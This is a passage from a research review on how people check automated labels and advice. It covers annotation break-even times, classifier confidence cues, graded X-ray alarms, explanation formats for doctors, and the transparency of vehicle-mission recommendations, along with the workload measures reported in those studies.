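In the document records, a was 0.30 and b was 1.08, which gives a break-even of about 10 per cent. For the IBM workers, we can count a message as confirmed if they found a label among the five suggestions, and as corrected if they opened the full list. The weak group's times then give an a of 0.69, a b of 1.57 and a break-even of 65 per cent, while the strong group's times give a break-even of 81 per cent. These two break-even figures are probably too high, because people opened the list for the more difficult messages, which would also have taken longer than average to label by hand. But the gap between 10 and 65 per cent is so wide that difficulty alone is unlikely to explain it.

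The main reason is that a right suggestion saves more work in some tasks than in others. Without a suggestion, the document staff would have had to find a value on a page and type it. The IBM workers had to read the message either way, and then only had to pick a label from a list they knew. With just two possible labels, each on its own key, a suggestion saves almost no work. If a is 0.95 and b is 1.05, break-even is 50 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve.

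Having more labels to choose from slows down labelling by hand, which favours suggestions, but it can also slow down corrections. Which effect is larger depends on the software. Desmond and colleagues recommend showing an alphabetical list beside the five suggestions, which might bring b close to 1 and break-even close to zero. Corrections do not always take extra time. In *Bias in the Loop*, people spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong pre-annotations and 55 on right ones.

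Missing labels lower the break-even point because the annotator has nothing to undo. With the rounded document figures, break-even was 12.5 per cent. If 71 per cent of the errors were omissions, as in the DALPHI experiment, and adding a missing label took as long as it would by hand, break-even would drop to 4 per cent. A model that leaves out doubtful labels may therefore do very well in a time study, but any labels that annotators fail to add will be missing from the finished data.

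### Annotation studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent annotation studies do not seem to have repeated DALPHI's combination of fixed reliability levels and workload ratings. *onPanda* (2026) includes only the workload ratings. Three annotators used a tool for correcting a language model's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They rated its workload at an average of 3.1 out of 10 on an adapted NASA-TLX, compared with 5.4 for Argilla and 6.8 for POTATO, two other annotation tools. One annotator said that ranking whole answers had required keeping a very long context in mind. The difference therefore seems to come from the kind of task as much as from the quality of the machine's text, though the sample of three annotators is very small.

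*AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) measured time but not workload. Eight experienced annotators labelled opinions in restaurant reviews by identifying the thing reviewed, its category, the opinion words and whether the opinion was positive. Suggestions from a language model cut the mean time per example by 30 per cent, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The model drew on examples already annotated, so its reliability could change during the work. By contrast, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that suggestions on subjective tasks made crowdworkers no faster, though they felt more confident and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. It is hard to say how reliable a model is when several answers are defensible.

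Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) studied labels of varying reliability in *Pre-annotation Matters*, but did not record time or workload. Two annotators corrected part-of-speech tags that several programs had assigned to text in an Alsatian dialect, then agreed on a final version. Measured against that version, 77 per cent of the least accurate program's tags were right, compared with 89 per cent for the most accurate program, a language model. The researchers conclude that the annotators adapted their effort to the quality of the tags they were given.

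The figures also suggest that the annotators corrected a little too little when the program was more accurate. Before their discussion, they changed about 19 per cent of the tags from the 77 per cent program, when 23 per cent needed changing, and about 8 per cent of those from the 89 per cent program, when 11 per cent did. They made about 84 per cent of the necessary number of changes with the worst program and about 70 per cent with the best. Some of the shortfall must reflect rules that the annotators settled only in discussion, but vigilance research would predict a proportionally larger shortfall with the better program.

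## Overriding an image classifier that signals its confidence

A classifier usually calculates a probability for each label, which a checker's screen can show as a percentage or as something simpler, such as a coloured border. This confidence cue could save the checker time if nearly all the wrong labels are marked as doubtful, because she can study the doubtful labels and skim the rest. If the classifier is often confident and wrong, the cue directs her attention away from many of the errors. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested both situations with a fast picture-sorting task.

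### Fifteen pictures in 18 seconds

Each page shows 15 photographs of cats, dogs and other small mammals, such as squirrels, with a label under each one. A green border means the classifier is at least 80 per cent confident in the label, and a yellow border means it is less confident. Participants correct wrong labels from drop-down lists. They have 18 seconds per page, or 1.2 seconds per photograph if they check them all. They start with a bonus of $5 and lose 25 cents for every label that is wrong at the end, whether they missed an error or introduced one.

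In the laboratory's 2024 experiment, 23 people recruited online each worked with four classifiers, one per block of five pages, in an order that varied between people. The researchers set the numbers of wrong labels and yellow borders in advance.

| Labels right | Wrong labels per page | Yellow borders per page | What the yellow borders marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 15 | 1 | 1 | The one error |
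| 14 of 15 | 1 | 5 | Mostly right labels |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 5 | All five errors |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 1 | At most one of the five errors |

The average bonus was $17.35 out of a possible $20, so about 11 of the 300 labels were still wrong at the end, down from 60 at the start.

The number of yellow borders affected how much a less reliable classifier hurt performance (interaction F(1, 66) = 9.05, p = 0.004). People finished with significantly fewer correct labels when the classifier was unreliable but looked confident than in any of the other three blocks. With the reliable classifiers, the number of yellow borders made no significant difference.

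Decision time also depended on the combination of reliability and confidence (F(1, 1139) = 9.63, p = 0.002), but this effect was much smaller than the effect on performance (partial eta squared of 0.01 versus 0.12). People corrected errors fastest when the classifier was reliable and confident, and slowest when it was unreliable and confident.

Participants' accounts may explain why confident errors took longest. Most commonly, people said they looked at the yellow borders first, and many then scanned the rest. When at least four of the five errors had green borders, people reached most of them late and had less reason to doubt them. They couldn't simply distrust green labels either, because 10 of the 14 or so were right. That is about 71 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent the border indicated.

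### What the decision time measures

The experiment timed only the pictures that started with a wrong label. Confirming a label required no action, so the experiment didn't measure how long people spent on right labels and can't show whether low reliability slows confirmation.

The correction times also need interpretation. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, which used a later version of the task, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) report mean times of between 9 and 10 seconds for each wrong picture. People corrected more than four pictures on an 18-second page, so these can't be separate stretches of time. The clock almost certainly started when the page appeared, so each time includes everything the person did before that correction.

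When a page has more errors, the average time to fix an error rises even if people work at the same speed. If each correction takes 2 seconds, a single error is fixed after 2 seconds, but five errors are fixed after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, an average of 6. Part of the gap between the fastest and slowest blocks in the 2024 experiment must come from errors waiting while others are corrected.

The interaction is harder to explain that way because it compares the two blocks in which the borders matched the errors with the two in which they didn't, and each pair has one reliable and one unreliable classifier. The evidence that misleading borders slow people down is therefore stronger than the evidence that low reliability does. But time did not differ significantly between classifiers with few and many yellow borders at either level of reliability. The study had 23 participants, one fewer than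 planned. By the researchers' calculation, that was enough to detect the effect on performance but not an effect as small as the one on time.

The software also had a fault. On one page of the confident, unreliable block, it treated two wrong labels as right and penalised people who corrected them. The researchers later refunded the penalties. If they left the scores unchanged, the fault could have lowered the average for that block, which had the worst performance, by up to 0.4 labels per page.

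*Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025; *Applied Ergonomics*, April 2026 volume) reports a replication, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came from the fault or from chance. Each person again used classifiers that differed in reliability and confidence. In most comparisons, people performed worse and took longer with the confident, unreliable classifier. They also trusted it less.

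### Errors that people can explain

Harris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of error matters when the classifier flags every error. Each of the 130 participants completed five pages, and each page had five wrong labels, all with yellow borders. For half the participants, the errors were cats labelled as dogs or vice versa, and for the rest they were other animals that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

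| | Cats and dogs confused | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Mean decision time | 9.6 s | 9.1 s |
| Rated understanding of how the classifier works, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.18 |

All three differences were significant but small. People who saw the unfamiliar animals could tell what was going wrong, since a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is bound to do badly on a squirrel. The others had to guess at causes such as the lighting or the angle. The two groups did not differ significantly in how willing they were to rely on the classifier.

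The reason people corrected fewer of the unfamiliar animals is less clear. Harris and colleagues say that the difference is small and could be spurious, which seems a better explanation than their other suggestion, that people may have become complacent because the classifier flagged its errors so dependably. The classifier did this for both groups, and no green label was wrong in either, so nobody could have missed an error by trusting a green border.

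The borders gave people perfect information. Some relied on it, correcting the yellow pictures and leaving the rest to the classifier, but many checked the green ones too. One participant complained that having to check every box "defeats the purpose of the algorithm". Checking the green pictures was not unreasonable, because a classifier that is wrong on 5 per cent of its green labels would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting all 50 right. Even someone who had checked all 50 and found no errors could not be sure that green labels were always correct.

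### Calibrated confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Ordinary image classifiers tend to be overconfident about kinds of objects that were not in their training pictures. One trained only on cats and dogs labels every picture as one or the other, and may label a squirrel a cat with high confidence. Developers can reduce this overconfidence by adding some pictures of other things to the training and changing how the classifier's answers are scored during training, so that it reports low confidence for unfamiliar pictures.

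*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of classifier in an Air Force laboratory study of trust with 130 participants. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) then analysed written comments from 130 people who had used one or the other. The task was a little faster, with 15 seconds for each page of 15 images of cats and dogs, and the classifier mislabelled an average of three images per page.

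Compared with people who had used the uncalibrated classifier, those who had used the calibrated one wrote more than four times as often that it was accurate when it was confident, and described it as unreliable about half as often. Meyers and colleagues cite related experiments in which people with calibrated classifiers performed better and decided faster. These results fit the 2024 experiment, where an unreliable classifier did much less harm if its yellow borders marked the errors.

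Calibration alone may not be enough to change decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that people's decisions followed a model's predictions more closely only after a further correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities. Neither adjustment changed how much people said they trusted the model. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence information did not help people use automated advice more accurately in vehicle control.

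Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. In the picture-sorting task, people had more pictures than they could examine carefully, so a border that showed them where to start was valuable. If they ignored the ten green pictures, they had 3.6 seconds for each yellow one instead of 1.2. Someone who sees one item at a time and has to study it anyway would gain much less from such a signal.

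### A graded alarm for X-ray images

Even accurate information about confidence does not always help. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a two-message alarm with a four-message one in a simulated subway security check. Eighteen graduate students had up to 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. Thirty per cent of the bags contained a forbidden item.

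The simple alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the system was less sure. Six students worked with a system that was right 70 per cent of the time, six with one that was right 80 per cent of the time and six with one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Zhou told them how reliable their system was. Each student judged 100 images with each alarm. The table, calculated from Zhou's settings, shows how often each graded message appeared and how likely the bag was to contain a forbidden item when it did.

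| Message | 70% reliability: bags per 100 | Share with an item | 90% reliability: bags per 100 | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

Zhou measured performance as sensitivity (d′), which combines the items people find with the false alarms they raise. With the simple alarm, people's sensitivity rose with reliability and was always higher than the system's alone, by about 70 per cent at the lowest reliability and 11 per cent at the highest. With the graded alarm, it rose between 70 and 80 per cent reliability, then fell to 1.87 at 90 per cent, compared with 2.56 for the system alone. If errors were evenly balanced, people would have been right on about 83 per cent of images when the system was right on 90 per cent.

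The two alarms differed significantly only at 90 per cent reliability, where the graded one was worse. Sensitivity did not differ significantly at 70 or 80 per cent, so the experiment gives little evidence that the extra messages helped. Zhou still recommends a graded alarm for less reliable systems, and the students in the 70 per cent group said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

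At 90 per cent accuracy, the messages did harm even though they seem to have given useful information. Only 16 of every 100 bags had one of the two hesitant messages, and those 16 included 6 of the system's 10 errors. Someone who followed the system on the other 84 bags and checked these 16 carefully should have done better than the system. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. With such an accurate system, the "Warning" message may also have led people to overrule advice they would otherwise have followed.

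Six people per group is very few for a result like this. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But with the graded alarm, the average student in the 90 per cent group was also less sensitive than the system. None of the differences in response time was significant.

### Confidence cues and rated workload

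The best evidence on how confidence cues affect workload comes from *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021). The 2024 and 2025 picture-sorting experiments and Zhou's experiment did not use the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and the published summary of Capiola and colleagues' replication lists no workload measure. In the 2021 study, 74 people, mostly students, checked a real image classifier's labels one picture at a time and could keep each label or type a better one.

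Each person worked through four blocks of 40 pictures. One block had no confidence cue. The other three showed the classifier's confidence as a colour (red, yellow or green), a percentage, or a bar graph of its five most probable labels. In every block, half the labels were right and half the pictures were cropped and blurred. People filled in the NASA-TLX after each block. Ingram and colleagues appear to have added up the six ratings, so the table shows their workload scores divided by six.

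| Cue | Mean time per picture | Workload | Labels kept | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 s | 37.4 | 46% | 7% |
| Colour | 17.1 s | 38.6 | 45% | 17% |
| Percentage | 18.2 s | 37.6 | 46% | 26% |
| Bar graph | 19.2 s | 38.4 | 47% | 50% |

The bar graph added 2.8 seconds (17 per cent) to the time spent on each picture and was significantly slower than all three alternatives. Workload hardly changed. The statistical test treated each person's four ratings as if they came from different people, which made it less sensitive, but the averages are so close that the bar graph probably added no more than about 5 points out of 100 to the workload score.

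The cues didn't improve people's decisions, either. Ingram and colleagues found no sign that cues led people to keep more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones, even for blurred pictures. People left 31 per cent of the wrong labels on blurred pictures unchanged, compared with 7 per cent on clear ones. Trust in the classifier was much the same with and without cues. Yet half the participants liked the bar graph best, and only 7 per cent preferred no cue, so people's preferences are a poor guide to whether a cue helps them.

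One possible reason is that these people had time to examine each picture. They spent about 17 seconds on each one, partly because they also had to rate how familiar it was, how accurate the label was and how much they trusted the classifier. Having judged the label's accuracy themselves, they may have had little use for the classifier's estimate. Ingram and colleagues also suspect that a confidence display can't improve trust in a classifier that is wrong half the time, and they recommend testing the displays at high and low reliability.

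Other experiments cover only part of this question. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) showed people distorted images with a suggested label and its confidence, and measured their workload with the NASA-TLX, but it varied how people were paid instead of how reliable the labels were. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people judged whether medical images were correctly aligned. Their overall workload was lower when they saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation. They were right 55 per cent of the time without the AI, 71 per cent with its verdict and 68 per cent with its verdict and an explanation, but they often failed to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

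*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) studied annotators at different stages of training a model. Explanations raised workload only among people with experience of AI. People who dislike effortful thinking generally reported a higher workload than people who enjoy it, except when they only had to accept or reject the model's predictions, without seeing explanations. Labels without explanations may therefore suit some checkers better.

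### Reliability, explanations and workload in one experiment

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining all the factors this report covers. They varied an AI's reliability from block to block, changed how it explained its decisions and collected a NASA-TLX workload rating after every block. The participants, 22 general practitioners, had to tell apart lung conditions with similar symptoms, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation.

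For each patient, the doctor first had up to 90 seconds to read the history, symptoms, test results and imaging findings. The AI's diagnosis then appeared, with an explanation that the doctor opened by clicking a button. The doctor then chose one of three diagnoses. Each doctor did eight blocks of five patients, one for every combination of high or low reliability and four explanation formats: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or text with the key evidence highlighted.

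This task differs a little from correcting a label, because the doctor gives a diagnosis whether or not the AI was right. Agreeing with the AI takes the same clicks as disagreeing, so if doctors took longer at low reliability, it was probably because they needed more time to decide.

| Explanation | Time, high reliability | Time, low reliability | Increase | Workload, both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
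| Decision tree | 79.0 s | 107.0 s | 28.0 s | 6.87 |
| Table | 85.2 s | 91.1 s | 5.9 s | 7.34 |
| Highlighted text | 87.3 s | 96.1 s | 8.7 s | 7.92 |
| Flowchart | 98.8 s | 112.6 s | 13.8 s | 8.35 |

Doctors took significantly longer per patient when the AI was less reliable, by 14 seconds on average. Their diagnoses were right 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.5 per cent at high reliability. But they did not find the work more demanding. The average workload score was 7.28 at low reliability and 7.95 at high reliability, the opposite of what one would expect, but this difference was not significant.

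The format of the explanation affected workload but made no significant difference to accuracy. The decision tree was significantly less demanding than the other three formats, and the flowchart had the highest workload score. Doctors trusted the highlighted text most, and more of them preferred it than any other format.

The decision tree had the lowest workload, but its users slowed down most when the AI became less reliable. It was the fastest format at high reliability and the second slowest at low reliability. Chu and colleagues think doctors may have spent the extra time verifying the AI's advice. A tree shows the steps of the argument, so a doctor who suspects a mistake may check it branch by branch, while a table has less of an argument to follow. The experiment did not record what people looked at, so this explanation is a guess.

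The workload result doesn't rule out an effect of reliability. Judging by the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with workload being up to about 0.9 points higher at low reliability, or 12 per cent of the average score. Chu and colleagues don't say how many of the AI's diagnoses were wrong at either reliability level, and with five patients in a block, the two levels may have differed by only one or two errors per block. They also don't state the range of their workload scale, so the scores can't be compared with those on the usual 0 to 100 scale.

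Some of the published figures are also hard to believe. Trust in the reliable AI averaged 4.66 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.10. With an average that high, the standard deviation could be that large only if nearly everyone gave either the highest or the lowest rating. If the standard deviations for trust are wrong, those for workload may be too.

The doctors also had time to form an opinion before they saw the AI's diagnosis, which may be why the AI rarely misled them and why its errors did not make the work feel harder. Checkers who see the label first don't have this protection. Because every block included an explanation, the experiment can rank the four formats but can't show whether any of them made the work less demanding than a diagnosis with no explanation.

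## Advice on vehicle missions, with more or less of its reasoning shown

Shayne Loft's research group at the University of Western Australia has used simulated military missions to test whether seeing more of a machine's reasoning makes its advice easier to check. People choose which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send to a search area, and a program called the Recommender advises them. The Recommender is sometimes wrong, and the researchers vary its transparency, meaning how much of its reasoning it displays.

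### The mission screen

A map shows each vehicle's route and three figures: its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. Another window gives the weight of each figure for that mission. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, people only need to compare the vehicles on one figure, but with 45, 45 and 10 they have to consider at least two. Hazards such as thunderstorms change a vehicle's figures by stated amounts, but only if they lie on its route. The Recommender offers the vehicle it ranks first as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the person selects one.

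The Recommender can err by overlooking a hazard or by adding or subtracting the wrong amount for one. For example, if the map gives a travel time of 20 minutes and a storm on the route adds 14, the Recommender might add only 10 and give a total of 30 instead of 34. How easily a person can catch this error depends on the display.

| Transparency | What the display shows | How to check a score |
|---|---|---|
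| Low | Taller table rows for figures with more weight | There is no score to check, so she works it out herself |
| Medium | Also the final score, here 30 | Find the storm on the map, add 14 to 20, and notice that 34 is not 30 |
| High | Also each hazard counted and the amount added, here 10 | Compare the 10 with the 14 on the map |

The researchers based these levels loosely on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's first level covers a system's goals, the second its reasoning, and the third its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

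Choosing between plans differs from correcting a label in ways that affect the results. There are only two plans, so rejecting wrong advice gives the person the right one, and it takes no more clicks than accepting. Almost all of the decision time is therefore spent judging the advice rather than fixing it. People can also check a mission's answer by arithmetic, and high transparency shows the steps. Someone deciding whether a message is about billing has no calculation to check, so seeing the reasoning behind a label may save her less work. In these experiments, people also learned after every mission whether they had been right, which label checkers often don't.

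### Varying reliability and transparency together

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups. Each group received automated advice from a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable and had either medium or high transparency, meaning it showed less or more of its reasoning. The researchers described it to participants as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" without giving the percentage. Each person completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each, and filled in the weighted NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, only at the end.

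For every mission, people chose a plan and said whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A mission counted as unreliable if the information contained any error, even when Plan A was still the better plan. So at the lower reliability level, the advice itself was right more than 65 per cent of the time.

The table shows averages for each level of reliability and transparency. The first row counts missions where Plan A was right and the person both chose it and judged the information correctly.

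| | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted and information judged correctly | 88% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0–100) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 57.6 | 53.0 |

People took 2.9 seconds less with the more reliable adviser, and there is good evidence that they changed their pace. In label checking, a gap like this could reflect fewer corrections. Here, 90 of the 120 missions were identical at both levels of reliability, including whether the advice and information were right, and an analysis of those missions alone found the same effects. People took longer over the same mission, with the same advice, when the adviser was less reliable in general, as Lijo's model predicts for people who expect more errors.

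With medium transparency, people were significantly less likely to accept correct advice from the less reliable adviser, but with high transparency, reliability made no significant difference to how often they accepted it. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency let people judge each piece of advice on its merits instead of relying on the adviser's record.

High transparency did not solve the opposite problem, over-reliance. People who had it rejected 76 per cent of the wrong plans from the less reliable adviser but only 65 per cent of those from the more reliable one. With medium transparency, people rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable adviser's wrong plans, so the extra information did not help there. People with high transparency may not have looked at it closely, or they may have misunderstood it. The experiment did not track eye movements, so it can't show which.

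### Why workload did not follow reliability

Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they did not replicate the common finding that people report less workload with more reliable automation. They don't explain why, but the statistics suggest that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With groups of this size, a difference in average workload had to be a little over 4 points to be significant, and transparency produced a difference of 4.6. The reported test statistic implies that the two reliability levels differed by about 3.5 points, though it doesn't show which was higher. If workload was higher with the less reliable adviser, the data are compatible with a true increase of nearly 8 points.

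The decision times also give reason to expect a small effect. People who decided more slowly tended to report a higher workload, but the correlation was only moderate. Based on that correlation, a slowdown of 2.9 seconds would go with a rise in workload of perhaps 2 to 4 points.

The extra question about the information may also have reduced the effect. Someone who only chooses a plan can skip most of the checking when the adviser is nearly always right. These participants had to judge the information on every mission, so a reliable adviser could save them less work.

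Each person also experienced only one level of reliability, which can hide real differences in workload, as in the typing experiment. But the same was true of transparency, and its effect was still large enough to detect.

### A rating after every mission

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured workload after each mission. The 131 students had 5 seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10, using a scale from research on air traffic controllers. Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, and so gave up to 200 ratings instead of one or two. The Recommender was right 75 per cent of the time, and students had at most 25 seconds per mission.

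Rating every mission means people don't have to summarise an hour of work from memory, and researchers can compare different kinds of mission within the same block. With one rating per block, the average can hide a rise in workload on some missions. However, a single number per mission can't separate mental demand from frustration, and giving the rating interrupts the work for 5 seconds, which is long compared with the roughly 11 seconds a mission takes.

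When people saw more of the reasoning behind the advice, they took 10.7 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 11.7 when they saw less. Their workload was also lower, at 4.24 instead of 4.52. They accepted more of the right plans (91 per cent, compared with 86) but rejected nearly the same share of wrong ones (73 per cent, compared with 72).

### Advice marked as doubtful

For 67 of the students, the Recommender also displayed a confidence cue, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The cue was accurate, as the first two rows of the table show.

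| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Missions in a block of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Missions with wrong advice | 5 | 20 |
| Right advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 10.3 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.18 | 4.47 |

People clearly used the cue. They took longer over doubtful advice, rejected it more often and found those missions more demanding. Yet the group with the cue did no better overall than the group without it. Going by the published rates, both groups accepted about 7 wrong plans per 100 missions. People with the cue caught more errors in the doubtful advice but fewer in the confident advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The differences in time and workload cancelled out in much the same way.

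Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that confidence cues may help more when people are busier, because the studies where graded alarms helped had people do a second task at the same time. This would fit the results for coloured borders in the fast picture-sorting task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, showing confidence estimates beside advice on collision problems also brought no benefit.

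The doubtful and confident missions also work as a small experiment on reliability, because each person received advice that was right 60 per cent of the time on some missions and 90 per cent on others. Workload ratings differed by 0.29 between the two kinds of mission, equivalent to about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is close to the 3.5-point gap between reliability levels in the 2023 experiment. The 0.29 difference was highly significant (p < 0.001) because everyone rated both kinds of mission many times. The conversion is crude, since the two questionnaires measure different things, but it suggests that the 2023 result reflects how hard a small effect is to detect with one rating per person.

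It is less clear why the doubtful missions were more demanding. The researchers assigned the cues to missions at random within each category, so the doubtful missions should not have been harder in themselves. But 40 per cent of them came with wrong advice, compared with 10 per cent of the confident ones. The extra workload could come from doubting correct advice, dealing with wrong advice, or both, and the averages don't separate these.

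### Less arithmetic or more reading

Transparency could reduce workload by saving people from reconstructing the machine's reasoning, or increase it by giving them more to read and check. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found signs of both in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They gave 142 students either no additional information, medium information (the Recommender's final scores) or high information (the scores and how it had calculated them). Each student did 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each set.

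| | No information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time for a correct decision | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Showing final scores without the calculations behind them seems to have combined two disadvantages, since people had three more figures per vehicle to verify and had to do the sums themselves. Showing the calculations as well put even more on the screen, but significantly reduced both time and workload compared with showing the scores alone.

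Even the fullest display did not make people faster than no information. This gives the second account weaker support than it seems to, because people who saw the information also had to say after each mission whether it was accurate, while the group without it only watched a three-second countdown. Some of the extra time and workload must come from this additional task. In the 2024 experiment, where people only chose a plan, showing the full reasoning made them a second faster than showing almost none.

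People chose the right vehicle 89 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 85 per cent without one. They also decided 1.3 seconds faster with a recommendation, but their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The additional information improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation. They were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had no recommendation (94 per cent compared with 93), perhaps because they examined it a little more closely.

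Transparency is most likely to save work when people would otherwise have to do the calculation themselves, and when the display shows each step in a form they can compare directly with the facts. Gegoff and colleagues think their display reduced workload because it used simple symbols and graphs, whereas other studies had mostly used text. Transparency is more likely to add work when people can judge an item quickly without it, or when it presents conclusions they must verify from scratch. Too much information can also be a burden. When human-factors researcher Amanda Bond studied people fishing with the help of autonomous systems, workload increased as transparency rose through three levels, and participants became overwhelmed without fishing any better.

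### Practice, and letting people choose

People may need time to learn a detailed display before it helps them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that compared fixed low and high transparency with a version that let people choose. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. The second experiment had 88 participants and three blocks of 50 missions. In the first block, high transparency made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. By the third, people with high transparency were faster than those with low transparency and better at telling right plans from wrong ones. A short trial of a new explanation cue could therefore miss a benefit that appears after an hour's practice.

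When people could choose, they requested high transparency on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it did not make them wait and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 people never requested it and 12 always did. People in the first experiment rated each mission's difficulty before choosing. The missions on which they requested more information averaged 5.5 out of 10, and the others averaged 3.9. This fits both accounts, because people seem to expect the extra detail to be worth reading only when the mission is hard.

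Having the choice did not make people's decisions more accurate than fixed high transparency, and it may have increased their workload. In the first experiment, NASA-TLX scores were higher after the block with a choice than after the block without one. The block with a choice had half as many missions, so the extra workload can't have come from more time on the task. In the second experiment, where people rated their workload after every mission, it did not differ significantly between the conditions, though the result was borderline (p = 0.050). Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the two experiments may have differed because they measured workload differently.

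### Easier decisions and easier agreement

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled their laboratory's six experiments comparing low and high transparency. On average, high transparency sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and helped people tell right plans from wrong ones. People accepted more of the right plans but did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they were more inclined to agree with the advice overall. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a wider meta-analysis, which found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, along with greater dependence on automation.

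Some of the saving in time and workload may therefore come from agreeing more readily. The high-transparency display makes this easy, because it puts a green outline around the better vehicle's bar for each figure. A user in a hurry can check that Plan A has the green outlines where the weights are highest, but this confirms only that the advice follows from the Recommender's own scores. If those scores don't account for a storm, the wrong plan will often have the green outlines, and the user will find the error only by comparing the bars with the map. A label checker faces the same risk if she checks that an explanation supports the label but doesn't compare the explanation with the item.

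The benefit of supporting information also depends on whether it fails together with the advice. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), on simulated air traffic control, concludes that showing people both the advice and the supporting information could help them when only the advice fails, but could harm them when both fail. In the vehicle missions, wrong advice always came from wrong information, which may be why more transparency did little to help people reject it.

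*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the same kind of missions and added feedback for people whose trust in the adviser was inappropriate, instructing them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed and workload, but the feedback did not make people's use of the advice more accurate.

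## How checkers learn a system's reliability as they work

An experimenter knows how reliable a block will be before it starts, but the checker usually has to find out from the labels. A drop in reliability gives her more to correct straight away, but it can make her more suspicious only once she notices it. Until then she checks too briefly, which in Lijo's model is a worse error than checking for too long. Anyone who compares blocks of 40 or 50 items therefore needs to know how quickly checkers notice a change in reliability.

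### Estimates after every vessel

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, followed this learning one decision at a time. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students sorted ships on a sea chart into six types. For each ship, the student chose a type, then saw an automated recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student used a slider to estimate how likely the next recommendation was to be right. The automation's reliability changed during most sessions without announcement.

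| Experiment | Vessels | Reliability of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest recommendation had a large effect on the next estimate, which rose if the recommendation was right and fell if it was wrong. In this task, that reaction was slightly mistaken because each set of eight or ten vessels contained a fixed number of errors, so one error made another a little less likely. Experimenters create the same pattern when they plant a fixed number of wrong labels in a block.

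### The learning rule that fitted best

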